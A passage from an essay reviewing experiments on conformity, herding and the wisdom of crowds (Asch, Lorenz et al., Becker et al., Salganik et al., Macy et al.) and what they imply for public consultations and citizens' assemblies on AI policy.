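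If the third umpire is right, there is no earlier attitude for an answer to misreport. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), want survey designers to act as architects, not archaeologists, and build "a defensible expression of value". An answer is then wrong if it was badly constructed, for example because it depended on an arbitrary starting number or because the person would disown it once she saw how she had reached it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest similar tests for AI systems that shape what their users want. The user should endorse the change on reflection, and it should rest on sound information, not manipulation. Designers can't avoid the architect's role by asking neutral questions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that there are infinitely many comparisons one could put to people, and that choosing a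 few requires a theory of what values are.

Slovic accepts that quite different justifications can be equally legitimate if people have thought them through. Two careful panels could therefore reach opposite conclusions about AI without either having made a mistake. An organiser who ran only one of them would have trouble presenting its conclusion as what the public thinks.

Another common aim of citizens' assemblies is to find terms that people can accept together. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, hold that citizens and their representatives owe one another a justification for the laws they would impose. The philosopher Philip Kitcher takes a related view of science, in which the people affected decide through deliberation which research matters. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) concludes from this view that even an AI that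 could perfectly predict the community's choice should not make it, because doing so would bypass the deliberation through which the community decides what it cares about.

Members of such an assembly are supposed to influence one another. Someone who votes for her second choice because a neighbour couldn't live with her first has not made an error. The assembly would err by reaching a settlement that its supporters couldn't justify to the people who have to live under it. The influences to worry about are intimidation and concealment, but not necessarily bargaining. Mansbridge argues in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* that self-interest and negotiation have a legitimate place when interests conflict.

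The imaginary panel in which support for a disclosure rule rose from 15 to 40 out of 50 therefore gets a different verdict depending on the organiser's purpose:

| Purpose | The 25 copied the first speaker | A one-sided briefing won them over | A good argument won them over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording attitudes | Distortion | Distortion | Distortion |
| Finding full-consideration attitudes | Distortion, unless he happened to hold the view they would reach | Distortion, unless the missing drawbacks would not have moved them | Improvement |
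| Building preferences | Distortion, if they would disown the reason | Distortion, since they lacked relevant considerations | Sound construction |
| Reaching joint terms | Acceptable only if they chose to defer to him | Unfair to anyone whom the drawbacks would hurt | Legitimate influence |

### From correlated answers to weaker public support

Suppose an organiser reports that 80% of a panel backs a rule and concludes that the public supports it. The argument for discounting that conclusion when the answers are correlated has four premises:

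1. The 80% figure serves as evidence about people outside the panel.
2. An answer adds to that evidence only so far as it reveals something the other answers don't.
3. When answers deviate together, each reveals less beyond the others.
4. Answers in public consultations on AI do deviate together.

So 80% agreement in this panel is weaker evidence of public support than 80% agreement among the same number of people judging independently. This argument requires only a fact about what the public supports, or would support after deliberating, and not a truth about how AI should behave. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects to reliance on consensus because majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms. That is a good reason not to infer that a popular rule is right, but the argument here is only about how popular the rule is.

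If everyone affected takes part, the panel's figure is not an estimate of what outsiders think. When an office of 50 people votes on its own chatbot, 40 yes votes are a majority regardless of how people decided. Members of an assembly that seeks joint terms can also accept a settlement for themselves without representing anyone else. But the 29 residents in Snohomish were writing recommendations for a whole county. Anyone who calls their terms acceptable to the county is predicting what the other residents would accept, and needs evidence for that.

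Weighting each answer by how much information it adds to the others makes sense when the organiser is estimating something, but it makes no sense to assign rights that way. A citizen who copies her sister's ballot still gets a vote, and an organiser can give fifty panelists equal votes without treating their answers as fifty separate pieces of evidence.

Inferring lost information from shared deviation is the step most likely to go wrong, because it matters what people deviate from. Suppose the organiser wants full-consideration attitudes, and 25 people change their minds over an argument that any well-run panel would have heard. Their answers have moved together towards what the organiser is trying to measure, so no information is lost. If they instead changed their minds because of who spoke first, a different panel might have gone the other way, and 25 new supporters provide little more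 information than one would. Contact alone doesn't cause such a loss. The book chapter *Independence Revisited* shows that votes can meet a jury theorem's independence condition even if the voters interact directly.

Experiments have shown that arbitrary anchors can shift people's stated preferences, but discussion groups in 21 deliberative polls converged only slightly on average. An organiser would therefore have to measure how much the answers in a given consultation deviate together before discounting them by any particular amount.

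Even a large reduction in effective sample size doesn't show that the public opposes the rule. If the correlation between members' answers is 0.05, a panel of 50 provides about as much statistical information as 14 independent people. But 14 people who have spent a weekend on a question may tell an organiser more about considered opinion than 50 who have never thought about it.

### Are any preferences independent?

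People pick up their views about AI from parents, films, newspapers and colleagues. Kanwal and Tran cite work from several disciplines on how social life and technology shape what people want. One might conclude that independence is a false ideal, because people have no preferences formed apart from social influence for a consultation to protect.

People's answers can be independent even when the same influences shaped their views. Suppose every school in a country teaches that machines should identify themselves, and 80% of adults agree as a result. Adults picked at random and questioned separately would still give independent answers. The teaching raised the share who agree, but it doesn't reduce the effective sample size, because it shaped the whole population that the organiser wants to learn about. The first speaker at a panel, by contrast, influences only the people in the room, and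 so can pull the panel's views away from those of the population it is meant to represent.

The objection has more force when the organiser wants to know what people would think after full consideration. The schooling may then be a source of error that the whole country shares, and a perfect random sample would reproduce it. Kanwal and Tran mention feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care and risk. Collecting more independent answers would not remove that influence.

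### Whether to deliberate about values at all

Social pressure may influence discussions of values more than argument does. Involve's *The impact of cognitive bias on deliberation* attributes this concern to Jane Mansbridge's 1983 book *Beyond Adversary Democracy*, but the passage it quotes comes from Tali Mendelberg's *The Deliberative Citizen* (2002). On matters of value, Mendelberg writes, "opportunities for deliberation are likely to turn anti-deliberative", and she recommends looking for alternatives. Part of her evidence is a mock-jury experiment by Kaplan and Miller. Jurors mostly exchanged information when setting compensation for damage, but responded mostly to normative influence when setting punitive damages, which depend more on values.

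In an essay published by the Context Institute, Mansbridge distinguishes "unitary" democracy, in which people with a common interest reason together until they agree, from "adversary" democracy, in which people whose interests conflict vote. On her account, a panel should be wary of consensus when its members' interests conflict, whether or not the topic is a matter of values.

Involve responds to this doubt by citing a deliberation on the US federal budget in June 2010, which brought together about 3,000 people in 19 communities. Conservatives became more willing to tax the very wealthy, and liberals became more willing to accept a 5% cut in discretionary programmes. Esterling and colleagues, who evaluated the event, credited open and balanced discussion and the shared goal of reducing the deficit. People can evidently change their minds about questions of values. But whether to reduce the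 deficit is partly a question of values too, and the organisers had settled it in advance. People who were anxious to get along would also have moved towards the middle, so the result is stronger evidence that participants changed their minds than that they were persuaded by arguments.

### Trust and embarrassment

Suppose ten people discuss whether a chatbot should alert a relative when a user talks about suicide. Eight are in favour. Ruth and Martin arrive opposed, but both end up saying yes. Ruth notices that the eight include a nurse and a man who lost his brother, and decides they probably understand the matter better than she does. Martin still thinks the alert would betray the user, but is too embarrassed to say so in front of the bereaved man.

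Martin's conformity is normative and Ruth's is informational, so a secret ballot would reveal only Martin's original "no." But Ruth changed her mind on trust, unlike the private converts in the research that Mendelberg reviews, who were persuaded by arguments and evidence.

Whether Ruth's new answer is better than her old one depends on what she is deferring about. The nurse may well know how often such alerts save lives, but doesn't know how Ruth weighs a life against a broken confidence. If their values differ, deferring could take Ruth further from the attitude she would hold after full consideration. If we instead treat Ruth and Martin as parties to joint terms, Martin has only failed to object to the rule, while Ruth has accepted it and would stand by it, although the only reason she could give an objector is her confidence in the others.

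Ruth's and Martin's yes votes add little to the other eight as evidence of public support, because both would have voted no if the group had leaned that way. Ruth's reasons for deferring may be excellent, and they may improve her answer, but they don't make it independent. The organiser can truthfully report ten votes for the alert, but those votes reflect at most eight separate judgments.

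## Experiments on factual estimates

Researchers can measure whether conformity makes people's answers less accurate when the question has a known answer, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. They ask people to guess, show them what others guessed, let them guess again, and compare both sets of guesses with the true number. The results have conflicted since 2011, partly because the experiments differed in who saw whose guesses, and partly because researchers defined a crowd's accuracy differently. No experiment can make this comparison for whether a chatbot should alert a relative when a user talks about suicide, because nobody can look up the answer.

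### The Zurich experiment

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students at ETH Zürich for 12 sessions of 12 students each. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about Switzerland: its population density, the length of its border with Italy, how many inhabitants Zurich had gained in 2006, and how many murders, rapes and assaults the country had registered that year. They estimated each answer five times. For two questions, they did not see the others' estimates between rounds. For another two, they saw the average of the group's previous estimates, and for the last two, they saw everyone's estimates from all earlier rounds. The researchers randomly assigned the questions to these conditions.

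An estimate within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, one within 20% earned 0.70, and one within 40% earned 0.35. The students learned the answers and their earnings only after the fifth round. They earned nothing for agreeing with one another, so those who moved towards the group's estimates presumably did so because they took them as evidence.

In both conditions with information, the estimates converged strongly, but the crowd's error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues measured this by sorting the 12 estimates. A group scored 6 if the truth lay between the sixth and seventh estimates, 5 if it lay outside those two but between the fifth and eighth, and so on, down to 0 if all the estimates were too high or all were too low. Groups with information scored about one point lower than groups without. Students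 with information also grew more confident than the others, as measured on a six-point scale after the first and last rounds.

According to a footnote, the first estimates were already less spread out in the conditions with information, before anyone had seen anyone else's. The researchers suspect that students avoided extreme numbers because they knew the group would see them. If so, an organiser who wants independent answers should collect them before the discussion and also tell people that the others won't see them.

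Whether the Zurich crowd was wise to begin with depends on how one averages it. The arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than individual first estimates in only 21.3% of cases, because a few enormous guesses dragged it upwards. Lorenz and colleagues therefore took the logarithm of each estimate before averaging. The mean of the logarithms beat the individuals in 77.1% of cases. Converting it back to an ordinary number gives the *geometric mean*, which gross overestimates affect much less:

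| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants per square kilometre | 184 | 2,644 | 132 |
| Zurich's gain in inhabitants | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 |
| Murders | 198 | 838 | 174 |
| Assaults | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 |

The researchers also calculated the crowd's error and diversity from the logarithms. On that measure, the error fell slightly under social influence, especially when students saw the average. On every question, the arithmetic mean they saw was too high and the geometric mean of their own estimates was too low, so moving towards the arithmetic mean took them towards the truth. This was luck, since the same movement would have made a crowd that started too high even less accurate.

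### More accurate people in an equally inaccurate crowd

In the first published reply, *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, Farrell (2011) pointed out that the students' individual estimates improved after they saw other people's, and linked their growing confidence to this improvement. By the diversity prediction theorem, they had to improve on average, because if the crowd's error stays the same and diversity falls, the average individual error falls by the same amount.

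Suppose the true value is 100 and four people guess 50, 70, 90 and 110. After seeing each other's guesses, they move to 75, 78, 82 and 85. The mean is 80 both times, so the crowd's average is no more accurate, but the average squared individual error falls from 900 to 414.5. The true value was within the range of the first guesses, but all the revised guesses are below it. The two people whose first guesses were closest have also moved further from the true value.

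*Reply to Farrell* (2011), by Rauhut and colleagues from the Zurich experiment, accepted that individuals had improved. But the students reported their confidence before they learned their earnings, so their success can't have reassured them. The reply is also more concerned with an outsider who consults a confident team and assumes that the truth lies among its opinions. After social influence, the truth often lies near the edge of the team's range of opinions. The organiser of a public consultation is in this outsider's position. Participants may be glad to have heard from each other, but an organiser who averages their answers gains nothing from it and may mistake their narrow spread for precision.

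Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, largely settle this part of the dispute. Applying the theorem before and after people influence each other, and subtracting, gives:

change in average individual error = change in crowd's error + change in diversity

When everyone ends up with the same estimate, individuals get worse on average only if the crowd's squared error rises by more than the initial variance of the estimates. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 trials (each one group answering one question) from six experiments, including the one in Zurich. The diversity of estimates fell in 90% of the trials. People who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse whenever their group's average improved. This was also true when the group's average got worse, except in networks dominated by one person, where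 people who revised did no better than chance.

Even the most accurate guessers tended to improve. Pilgrim and Becker identified them by ranking people by their errors on other questions, since anyone picked for a lucky guess would probably do worse the next time anyway.

### Where the crowd starts

The dispute over the crowd's own accuracy took longer to sort out. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, simulated 100 people whose estimates change continuously:

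rate of change = α × (group average − current estimate) + β × (first estimate − current estimate) + noise

Here α is the strength of social influence and β is a person's attachment to their first estimate. The truth doesn't appear in the equation, so influence pushes the crowd in the same direction wherever the truth lies. Like the Zurich estimates, the simulated first estimates have a long tail of high guesses, so their arithmetic mean is about 43% above their geometric mean. As people move towards the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean rises.

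If the true value is about two and a half times the initial geometric mean, almost any amount of influence makes the crowd more accurate. If it is about 10% above the mean, moderate influence helps, but strong influence moves the crowd past the true value and leaves it less accurate than before. If it is about 13% below, any influence does harm. The initial diversity is the same in all three cases. Diversity also matters, because a wider spread of estimates puts the arithmetic mean further above the geometric mean, so the crowd can drift further. Mavrodiev and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad for crowds in general. They misreport the experiment they are modelling, stating that the crowd's error rose when Lorenz and colleagues reported a slight fall.

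Whether equal influence is best also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in 99 groups. For each of 54 tasks, they checked whether a bell curve or a distribution with a long upper tail fitted the first estimates better. Groups were more accurate with evenly spread influence when the estimates followed a bell curve, but with concentrated influence when they had a long tail. Concentrated influence helps with a long tail because a plain average includes every absurd guess, while a person who happens to dominate the group probably didn't make one.

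That is a weak reason to let someone dominate a consultation about AI. Taking the median would limit the damage from absurd guesses without giving anyone extra influence. A rating scale from 0 to 10 also limits how extreme any answer can be.

### Who sees whom

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, varied whose estimates participants could see. The 1,360 online participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal, the candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Each person made one estimate alone and then revised it twice, and more accurate answers earned more money. In 13 decentralised networks of 40 people, each person saw the average estimate of four others. In 13 centralised networks of 40, one person saw the average of the other 39, who saw only that person's estimate. Participants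 didn't know which kind of network they were in. Another eight groups of 40 revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

The table gives the error of each group's mean, in standard deviations of the first estimates:

| Condition | First estimate | Last estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No information about others | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Decentralised network | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central person pulls towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
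| Centralised, central person pulls away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In the decentralised networks, the standard deviation of the estimates fell by 43%, yet the mean became more accurate in 12 of the 13 networks. A crowd can therefore become more accurate even as it loses diversity.

People with accurate first estimates moved less towards their neighbours than others did, which pulled the mean towards the accurate estimates. If everyone had moved equally far, the mean would have stayed roughly where it was. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018), the dissertation that includes this study, reports a correlation of 0.41 between a person's initial error and the size of their revision. This is partly because people with bad estimates usually start further from their neighbours and have further to move. Controlling for that distance lowers the correlation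 to 0.25. Decentralised groups also improved more when their accurate members stayed closer to their first estimates. Becker thinks the Zurich experiment, with only 24 group answers in each condition, was too small to detect the improvement that this model of influence predicts.

In the centralised networks, the outcome depended largely on the central person's estimate, which moved the group towards the truth in 30 of 57 cases, little better than chance. Choosing that person more carefully would hardly have helped, because accuracy on one kind of question barely predicted accuracy on another, with average correlations of about 0.04 for counts and 0.03 for percentages.

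National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* describes a study in which people guessed the number of sweets in a jar. Seeing random earlier guesses made the crowd less accurate, but seeing the best guess so far, which an experimenter who knows the answer can pick out, brought the crowd's estimate back to a sensible figure. Nobody could run a consultation on values this way, because the organiser would have to know the right answer to pick the best one.

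How people see others' answers also matters. In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence and estimation accuracy*, people in groups of 12 followed an average considerably more than a list of the individual estimates. In the Zurich experiment too, the truth moved further towards the edge of the range of estimates when students saw only the average. A running percentage on a screen might influence people more than individual votes would, although both experiments used numerical estimates, not votes.

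### Who answers first

In Zurich and in Becker, Brackbill and Centola's networks, everyone wrote down an estimate before learning anything about the others. Frey and van de Rijt (2021) removed that step in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*. Their participants chose between two answers one after another, and those in the influence condition could see earlier choices. The appendix compares the two conditions on 25 questions per session. In the first four sessions, the majority was correct on 91 of 100 questions when people answered independently and on 78 when they could see earlier choices. Frey and van de Rijt report that the independent condition had more correct majorities in every session except one, which was a tie.

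Individual answers nevertheless improved on average, according to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a summary by the European University Institute, where van de Rijt works. The cascade model predicts that each person gains a little from the earlier choices, while the majority loses most of the benefit of its size.

In a second experiment, Frey and van de Rijt had 100 people answer each question online, one after another. On easy questions, later participants eventually corrected early mistakes. On difficult ones, if the first couple of people were wrong, the majority was still wrong after 100 answers. Participants sometimes used their own knowledge, which the simplest cascade model assumes they ignore, but on difficult questions too few of them knew enough to correct the early mistakes.

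Frey and van de Rijt contrast this with earlier experiments in which people voted independently and then revised their votes after seeing how others voted. Social information made those groups more accurate. The difference is that everyone had already recorded their own judgment, which could affect what the others saw. When a facilitator goes round a table asking for opinions, the last speaker may never share their first impression.

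### When people give reasons

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people could explain their estimates to each other, rather than only see each other's numbers on a screen. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 audience members answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions, before answering all eight again on their own.

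The researchers had complete data for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. Answers from one or two groups were no better than the first estimates of the same number of people, so the advantage came from combining several groups. Crowd averages improved by less than 3% on questions people hadn't discussed, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the advantage.

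As in Zurich, people within a group converged. But the averages of different groups moved further apart, so the answers of two people from the same group were now more alike relative to the rest of the audience's. Combining the final answers of people from different groups gave 26% less error than combining the same number of answers from whole groups. Five final answers combined, each from a different group, were more accurate than the average of everyone's first estimates.

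A group can correct even a shared error if someone gives a good reason. The agreed answers were less biased than the groups' initial averages, though the statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.03). They were also more accurate than seven simple rules for combining the five first estimates. These rules included taking the median, following the most confident person, and giving more weight to people who changed their answers least, an idea from *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*.

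Navajas and colleagues repeated the procedure in a laboratory with 100 students in 20 groups. The average of four groups' estimates was again more accurate than the average of the 5,180 first estimates from the auditorium. When asked how they had reached agreement, the students rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10 on average, and following whoever sounded most confident between 6.0 and 6.9, depending on the question. These scores are close enough to suggest that both happened, and people may prefer to remember reasoning.

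Almaatouq and colleagues point out that talkative, persuasive or stubborn members can dominate a discussion even when everyone is free to speak, which makes it resemble a centralised network. They use this to explain why discussion sometimes produces better estimates than exchanging numbers and sometimes worse ones.

### Influence and accuracy together

Pilgrim and Becker's model accounts for much of the disagreement between these experiments. In it, people repeatedly replace their estimates with a weighted average of their own and other people's. The crowd's final mean is therefore a weighted average of the first estimates, and each person's weight is their influence. The shift in the mean, in standard deviations of the first estimates, is:

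shift = variation in influence × correlation between influence and error

The variation in influence is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average, so it is zero if everyone has equal influence. An error is positive if the estimate is too high. Suppose a crowd's mean is 0.6 standard deviations too high and the variation in influence is 0.5. If the correlation between influence and estimates is −0.4, people with lower estimates tend to have more influence, so the mean falls by 0.2 standard deviations and the crowd's error falls to 0.4. If the correlation is +0.4, the error rises to 0.8.

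How unequal influence is depends largely on who sees whose answers, and in what order. A central person in a network has far more influence than the rest, and so does the first person to answer in public. Whether this inequality makes the crowd more accurate depends on who has the influence. Pilgrim and Becker use *calibration* for influence going to accurate people and *herding* for influence going to people close to the group's average. In their model, the crowd improves if calibration outweighs herding, unless calibration is so strong that the crowd overshoots the truth. They couldn't measure either in the six experiments, because the data don't show how much each person influenced the others.

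In a consultation on values, the organiser can still collect private answers first and decide who sees whose answers. But checking whether influence went to the right people would require knowing what each participant would think after full consideration. In Becker, Brackbill and Centola's study, the participants who held firm tended to be those who had counted or estimated well. On a values question, such as whether chatbots should contact relatives, someone who won't change their answer may have thought about it more than the other participants, or may simply feel more strongly.

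## Experiments on opinions, ratings and anchors

Unlike the students in Zurich, participants in a public consultation are not paid for correct answers, and often no correct answer exists. Researchers can still detect influence by randomly assigning people to see different things and comparing their answers. A difference between the groups shows that people responded to what they saw, but not whether their answers got better or worse.

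It also does not show whether people changed their minds or only what they said. Psychologists call going along outwardly *public compliance* and a real change of opinion *private acceptance*. BCcampus' *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming* describes private acceptance as the normal result of informational influence.

### Agreeing with a wrong answer

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which a student sat with six to eight others who worked for Asch. Each person announced in turn which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. People who judge such lines alone are wrong less than 1% of the time. The 123 students chose the majority's wrong line 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of them never did.

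A single opponent had little effect, and students answered wrongly 3.6% of the time. Two opponents raised this to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, but fifteen had no more effect than three. Unanimity mattered much more than the size of the majority. If one other person gave the correct answer, students went wrong only a quarter as often. Even a dissenter who picked a worse line than the majority's brought errors down to 9%. If opinions work the same way, three people agreeing in succession at a discussion table may exert nearly all the pressure a group can, and one early dissenter could relieve it even if nobody shares her view.

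In interviews afterwards, some of the students who had yielded said they had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the majority was right. Others hadn't wanted to spoil the results, or took their disagreement as a sign of a defect they had to hide. Many suspected that the majority were "sheep" following the first person to answer, but still went along with them. All the students who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason to distrust exit questionnaires that ask participants whether they felt pressured.

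Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, tried to separate the two motives by removing the audience. They had 101 students at New York University judge lines in 36 rounds. In 24 of those rounds, three other participants all gave the same wrong answer. Some students sat with the three and spoke their answers aloud. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and watched lights that supposedly showed what three fellow students had chosen. Some wrote down their own judgment before learning anyone else's, either on an unsigned sheet they later threw away or on a signed sheet they handed in.

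The table gives the average number of errors per student in the majority's direction:

| Condition | Nothing written first | Unsigned sheet | Signed sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 | 1.67 | 2.52 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the best groups | 12.47 | not tested | not tested |

Anonymity on its own removed only about a sixth of the errors. Deutsch and Gerard conclude that many students treated the others' answers as evidence. But they learned from a questionnaire that many students hadn't realised their answers were anonymous. Anonymity would probably have removed more errors if those students had known about it.

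Deutsch and Gerard told some of the students behind partitions that twenty groups were competing and that the five with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. Although the prize rewarded accuracy, these students made twice as many errors as the others behind partitions. Seven of the fifteen mentioned feeling obliged to their group, while none of the students without a prize did. Normative pressure can therefore survive anonymity if people feel they belong to a team. Citizens' assemblies spend days building that feeling, so an anonymous vote at the end may not remove all the pressure.

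Writing an answer first protected students much better than anonymity did. Part of the protection may have come from fear of looking inconsistent. Students who wrote on a pad that let them erase each answer immediately, so that nobody could read it, averaged 3.90 errors, fewer than students who wrote nothing but more than those who wrote on paper. An organiser who collects private answers before a discussion can expect less copying. Participants might, however, cling to a first answer that a good argument ought to change. The experiment with lines could not test this, because there was no good argument for choosing the wrong line.

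### From lines to political opinions

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment at the University of Bern with 210 students, each sitting among five accomplices. In the six rounds where the accomplices gave a wrong answer, students followed them 33% of the time. A second group earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer and gave wrong answers 25% of the time.

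The same groups then answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics aloud. Franzen and Mader decided at random whether the accomplices would say yes or no to each:

| Question | Students saying yes after others said yes | Students saying yes after others said no |
|---|---|---|
| More power for the federal government? | 27% | 3% |
| More power for trade unions? | 72% | 29% |
| More power for the employers' association? | 44% | 6% |
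| More liberties for citizens? | 81% | 33% |
| More freedom for companies? | 46% | 8% |

The average difference is 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader call astonishingly close to the 33% result for lines. But the two figures measure different things. People who judge lines alone make almost no mistakes, so the 33% shows how far the group moved people from their independent answers. The 38 points are the gap between two groups pressured in opposite directions, because no student answered the political questions alone. If the pressure was equally strong in both directions, it moved each group by about 19 points.

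An older experiment by Crutchfield, which Franzen and Mader review, did include people who answered alone. Of these, 19% agreed that society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who answered anonymously but under group pressure. Only 90 people took part in that comparison.

Franzen and Mader didn't ask the students for their opinions again in private, so nobody knows how many had changed their minds. Macmillan's psychology textbook cautions that people who conform may not have changed their minds for long, and cites a 2014 experiment on ratings of attractiveness. The students in Bern had also just judged lines with the same group for ten rounds. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who started with the harder task, judging lines from memory, yielded more often across both tasks, perhaps because giving in once makes it easier to give in again.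 Some of the Bern students' agreement with the group on politics could therefore have come from having already given in on the lines.

Encouraging people to take a question seriously may not make them more independent. According to Franzen and Mader's review, Baron and colleagues had people identify suspects alongside two of the experimenters' accomplices, who gave wrong answers. The chance of a $20 reward for accuracy halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was difficult. Someone who finds a question about AI agents difficult, and badly wants to get it right, may therefore rely more on other people's answers. Franzen and Mader also point out that the statements they used were moderate and that the students may rarely have thought about them, so people with firm views on chatbots could be much harder to influence.

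### Parallel worlds

People can also influence each other without meeting, for example through a running total on a screen. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them, and download the ones they wanted. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads.

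Having eight worlds let the researchers check whether the same song was downloaded most in each one. With only one world, the most downloaded song would have looked like the one people liked best. Every world had the same songs and listeners were assigned at random, so large differences between worlds would have to come from the order in which people arrived and what they happened to choose. To estimate how much variation to expect without influence, the researchers repeatedly split the independent listeners into two random halves and compared them.

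A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between those halves. In every world, the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular ones less popular, than among independent listeners. Both effects grew in a second experiment, where the site listed the songs in order of downloads. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Visible download counts thus made people agree more within each world but made it harder to predict what they would agree on. An organiser who runs one consultation can see the agreement, but not how much the result would vary if the consultation were repeated.

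Running several worlds also gives an estimate of the effective sample size, which a single event can't provide. Suppose eight panels of 200 people vote separately on a rule that has about 50% support, and the results have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If people had voted independently, the standard deviation would have been √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 points. Panels of independent voters would have a standard deviation of 10 points if they had 0.25/0.1² = 25 members each. So each panel of 200 gives about as much information as 25 independent people, although eight panels are too few for a precise estimate. The estimate also misses anything that affects all eight panels equally, such as a slanted briefing, because it doesn't make their results differ.

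Participants in the music experiment had no contact with each other, so they had little reason to download a song just to fit in. But a high download count may have affected which songs they tried as well as how much they liked them. If a consultation website lists proposals by popularity, the proposals at the bottom may fail because few people read them.

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, applied the same method to politics. They recruited 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for two experiments and showed them 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, including one about robot lawyers. In eight worlds, participants saw whether earlier Democrats or Republicans were more likely to agree with a statement. In two others, they saw nothing about earlier answers.

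In the first experiment, the average gap between the parties was 8 to 10 percentage points without this information and 21 to 29 points with it. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. The party gap among the first ten people to answer predicted the gap among everyone who followed, with a correlation of 0.67. Opinions in the worlds without influence were a worse predictor, though the paper reports that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

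Macy and colleagues designed the survey to make influence strong. They picked statements on which people had few prior opinions, coloured the text red or blue, and began each question with "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". Their results therefore show what can happen with a new issue, but not how often it happens. They also didn't check whether participants still held the same opinions later. Many questions about AI are new to the people answering them, though, so a panel could split along party lines simply because of who spoke first.

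In the second experiment, participants had to pick an explanation for their party's position and predict which party would agree more, with a $100 prize at stake, before giving their own opinion. Influence was weaker, and the uninfluenced worlds now predicted the results better than the first ten people did (0.69 against 0.42). Macy and colleagues think the extra tasks shifted attention from other people's answers to the content of the statements. If they are right, an organiser might reduce herding by asking participants to think through the reasons on each side before they vote.

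Some herds correct themselves over time. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, examined what happens after early participants make an inferior option popular. Macy and colleagues report that he found the music worlds gradually converging on the choices of independent listeners. A download count changes with every choice, so people who ignore the crowd weaken its influence on those who come next, whereas a label that names only the leading side stays the same until the lead changes. Macy and colleagues used such a label and found no convergence between the first and last thirds of their participants, though they can't rule it out over a longer period. In any case, an assembly of 29 people has few later voters to correct the early ones.

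### One planted vote

In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) summarises an experiment that he ran with Lev Muchnik and Sinan Aral on a news website whose users voted comments up or down. According to MIT News, the researchers randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. A single artificial up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up. For example, if 100 in every 1,000 viewers would have done so anyway, about 132 did after the artificial vote. Comments that received an artificial up-vote had final ratings 25% higher on average.

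An artificial down-vote also attracted more down-votes, but other users corrected it with up-votes, and the two reactions cancelled out in the final ratings. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the music experiment, suggested that people on this site may have been inclined to vote positively. Up-votes led to more up-votes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics or IT. A consultation on AI touches both kinds of topic, so it is hard to predict from these results how strongly its participants would herd.

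A comment's rating can rise because people judge it differently or because different people decide to vote. The researchers could observe the same users repeatedly, so they checked whether the artificial votes had attracted mainly people who usually vote comments up. They found little sign of this. The proportion of up-votes changed within groups of users, and Taylor concludes that opinion change was at least a significant part of the effect. The researchers measured opinion by clicks on a website and did not ask users a week later what they thought of the comment, which they may have forgotten by then.

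### Anchors without a crowd

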